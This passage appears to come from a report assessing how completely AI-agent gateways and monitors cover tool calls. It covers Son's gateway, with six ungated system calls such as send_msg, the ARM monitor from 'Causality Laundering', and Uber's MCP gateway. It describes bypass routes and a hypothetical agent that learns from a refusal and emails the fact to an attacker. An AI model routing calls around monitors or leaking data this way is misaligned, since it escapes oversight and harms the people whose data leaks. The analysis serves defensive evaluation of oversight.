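| MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

The six ungated system calls are `put`, `fetch`, `kv_set`, `kv_get`, `send_msg` and `recv_msg`. They reach resources that the gateway is supposed to protect, and Son plans to gate them in a later version. The ten paths in the fourth column only read descriptive information or don't touch a protected resource. Leaving them unchecked seems reasonable, although Saltzer and Schroeder's principle covers reads too.

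The paper describes two read-only host functions in the code, but its test program counted three. This small discrepancy shows why a path list should name every path and not just give totals.

Son also ran a test program that submitted each of the 20 MCP tools to the gateway as a dry run, which produces a decision without running the tool, and confirmed that the gateway denied a dangerous call. A separate test suite made calls through the MCP functions and checked the results against the gateway's counters. It also tested whether the gateway refuses calls when the language model it uses for checking is unavailable.

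The dry runs are good evidence that the gateway returns a decision when it receives a request about a tool. They can't show that the tool never runs without such a request. That claim depends on the argument from the code. The counters are the gateway's own, so, like any gateway's log, they miss calls that bypass it. Son doesn't report a comparison with an independent log.

Son notes that the argument from the code also has limits. It covers only direct calls from the sandbox to the system, and it assumes that the compiler isolating the agents has no exploitable bugs. Son leaves connections to outside MCP servers over Streamable HTTP to future work, so the 20 tools don't represent the mix of remote services that most companies use.

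Of the 49 paths that Son thinks need a decision, 43 (88%) get one. This figure counts paths, whereas the retailer's coverage was measured in calls. Measured that way, coverage could be complete for an agent that used only the host functions and zero for a program that did all its work through `send_msg`.

Coverage also doesn't measure whether the gateway's decisions are right. On Son's benchmark, the gateway decided on all 101 tool calls, but it allowed 7 of the 37 dangerous ones and blocked 9 of the 64 harmless ones.

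Despite these limits, the revised paper is more useful to a buyer than the original claim of 100% because it identifies the six calls to restrict by other means.

### "Causality Laundering" and assumed coverage

ARM, the monitor in *Causality Laundering*, checks every tool call only because the paper assumes that calls have no other route. In the paper's threat model, a single agent acts on the world only through tool calls, and an attacker can plant text in tool results but can't change the agent's code or the monitor.

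The paper examines how information can leak even when a tool call is refused. For example, if ARM refuses an agent's attempt to read a protected file, the agent may infer from the refusal that the file exists and then email that fact to an attacker. ARM therefore records the refusal and treats the next tool call as possibly influenced by it.

ARM blocked all three kinds of attack in the evaluation. The attacks tested how ARM judges the calls it receives, which is a fair way to study this kind of leak, but they provide no evidence about calls that bypass ARM.

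The same limit applies to the paper's main guarantee, that untrusted data can't lead to an "allow" verdict on a sensitive call without passing a check. The retailer's 60 direct ticket calls would never get a verdict, so they could delete every ticket without violating the guarantee.

Missed calls are a bigger problem for a monitor like ARM than for one that judges each call separately. If the agent sent the email through an in-process function, ARM wouldn't receive that call and would attach the warning to a later, possibly harmless one. A company would need to measure coverage before using ARM.

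### Uber's gateway

Uber reported in October 2026 that its MCP gateway hosts over 800 servers and 5,000 tools. Most companies have to find their servers before they can register them. Uber's AutoCrawler program scans the company's registry of interface definitions, the files that describe what each internal service can do. For each service, AutoCrawler creates or updates an MCP server entry and its tools. It also adds servers that teams wrote specifically for MCP, and every new tool starts disabled.

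In their 2026 talk *How Uber Runs 60K AI Agents*, Meghana Somasundara and Rush Tehrani of Uber said that a language model writes the tool descriptions and service owners choose which tools to expose. An owner's change becomes a proposed code change, which goes through a security scan before the gateway uses it.

Uber brings clients to the gateway largely by making it convenient:

- **Agent Builder:** People who build agents without writing code mention a server by name in the agent's instructions and can select individual tools.
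- **Agent SDK:** Developers list servers in a configuration file, and the SDK loads them automatically.
- **Coding agents:** A command-line tool called AIFX adds servers to Claude Code, Cursor and similar programs.

Uber also deprecated the one-off environments that teams had set up. This should reduce direct connections, since developers have less reason to build their own when the approved route is easier.

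The Agentic AI Foundation's *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP* places the gateway "between every agent and every service at Uber". But neither that article nor the talk explains what happens if an agent tries to reach a service without going through the gateway. AIFX can add both local and remote servers, and the speakers don't say whether the gateway allows or blocks calls to the local ones. They also don't discuss functions inside agents built with the SDK, or searches that a model provider runs.

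It is also unclear from the talk and the article whether Uber's services accept direct calls from agents. The gateway translates MCP calls into the protocols the services already use, "without requiring changes to the underlying services", so the original interfaces presumably remain available to other programs. Uber's access rules may well block agents from using them.

The 800 servers and 5,000 tools are what the gateway offers, and the 60,000 weekly tasks are agent runs. None of these figures is the share of agents' tool calls that pass through the gateway. Snap's figure of millions of calls a week isn't a share either, and those calls could be nearly all of its agents' calls or a small part of them. A gateway in front of one ticket server could have better coverage than either of these gateways if the agents using it had no other tools.

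AutoCrawler gives Uber a starting point for measuring coverage, because it lists internal services that agents might call. If those services log who calls them, Uber could count the requests from agents and compare that count with the number the gateway forwarded. Uber would still need client telemetry for local servers and in-process functions, and the model providers' records for hosted tools.
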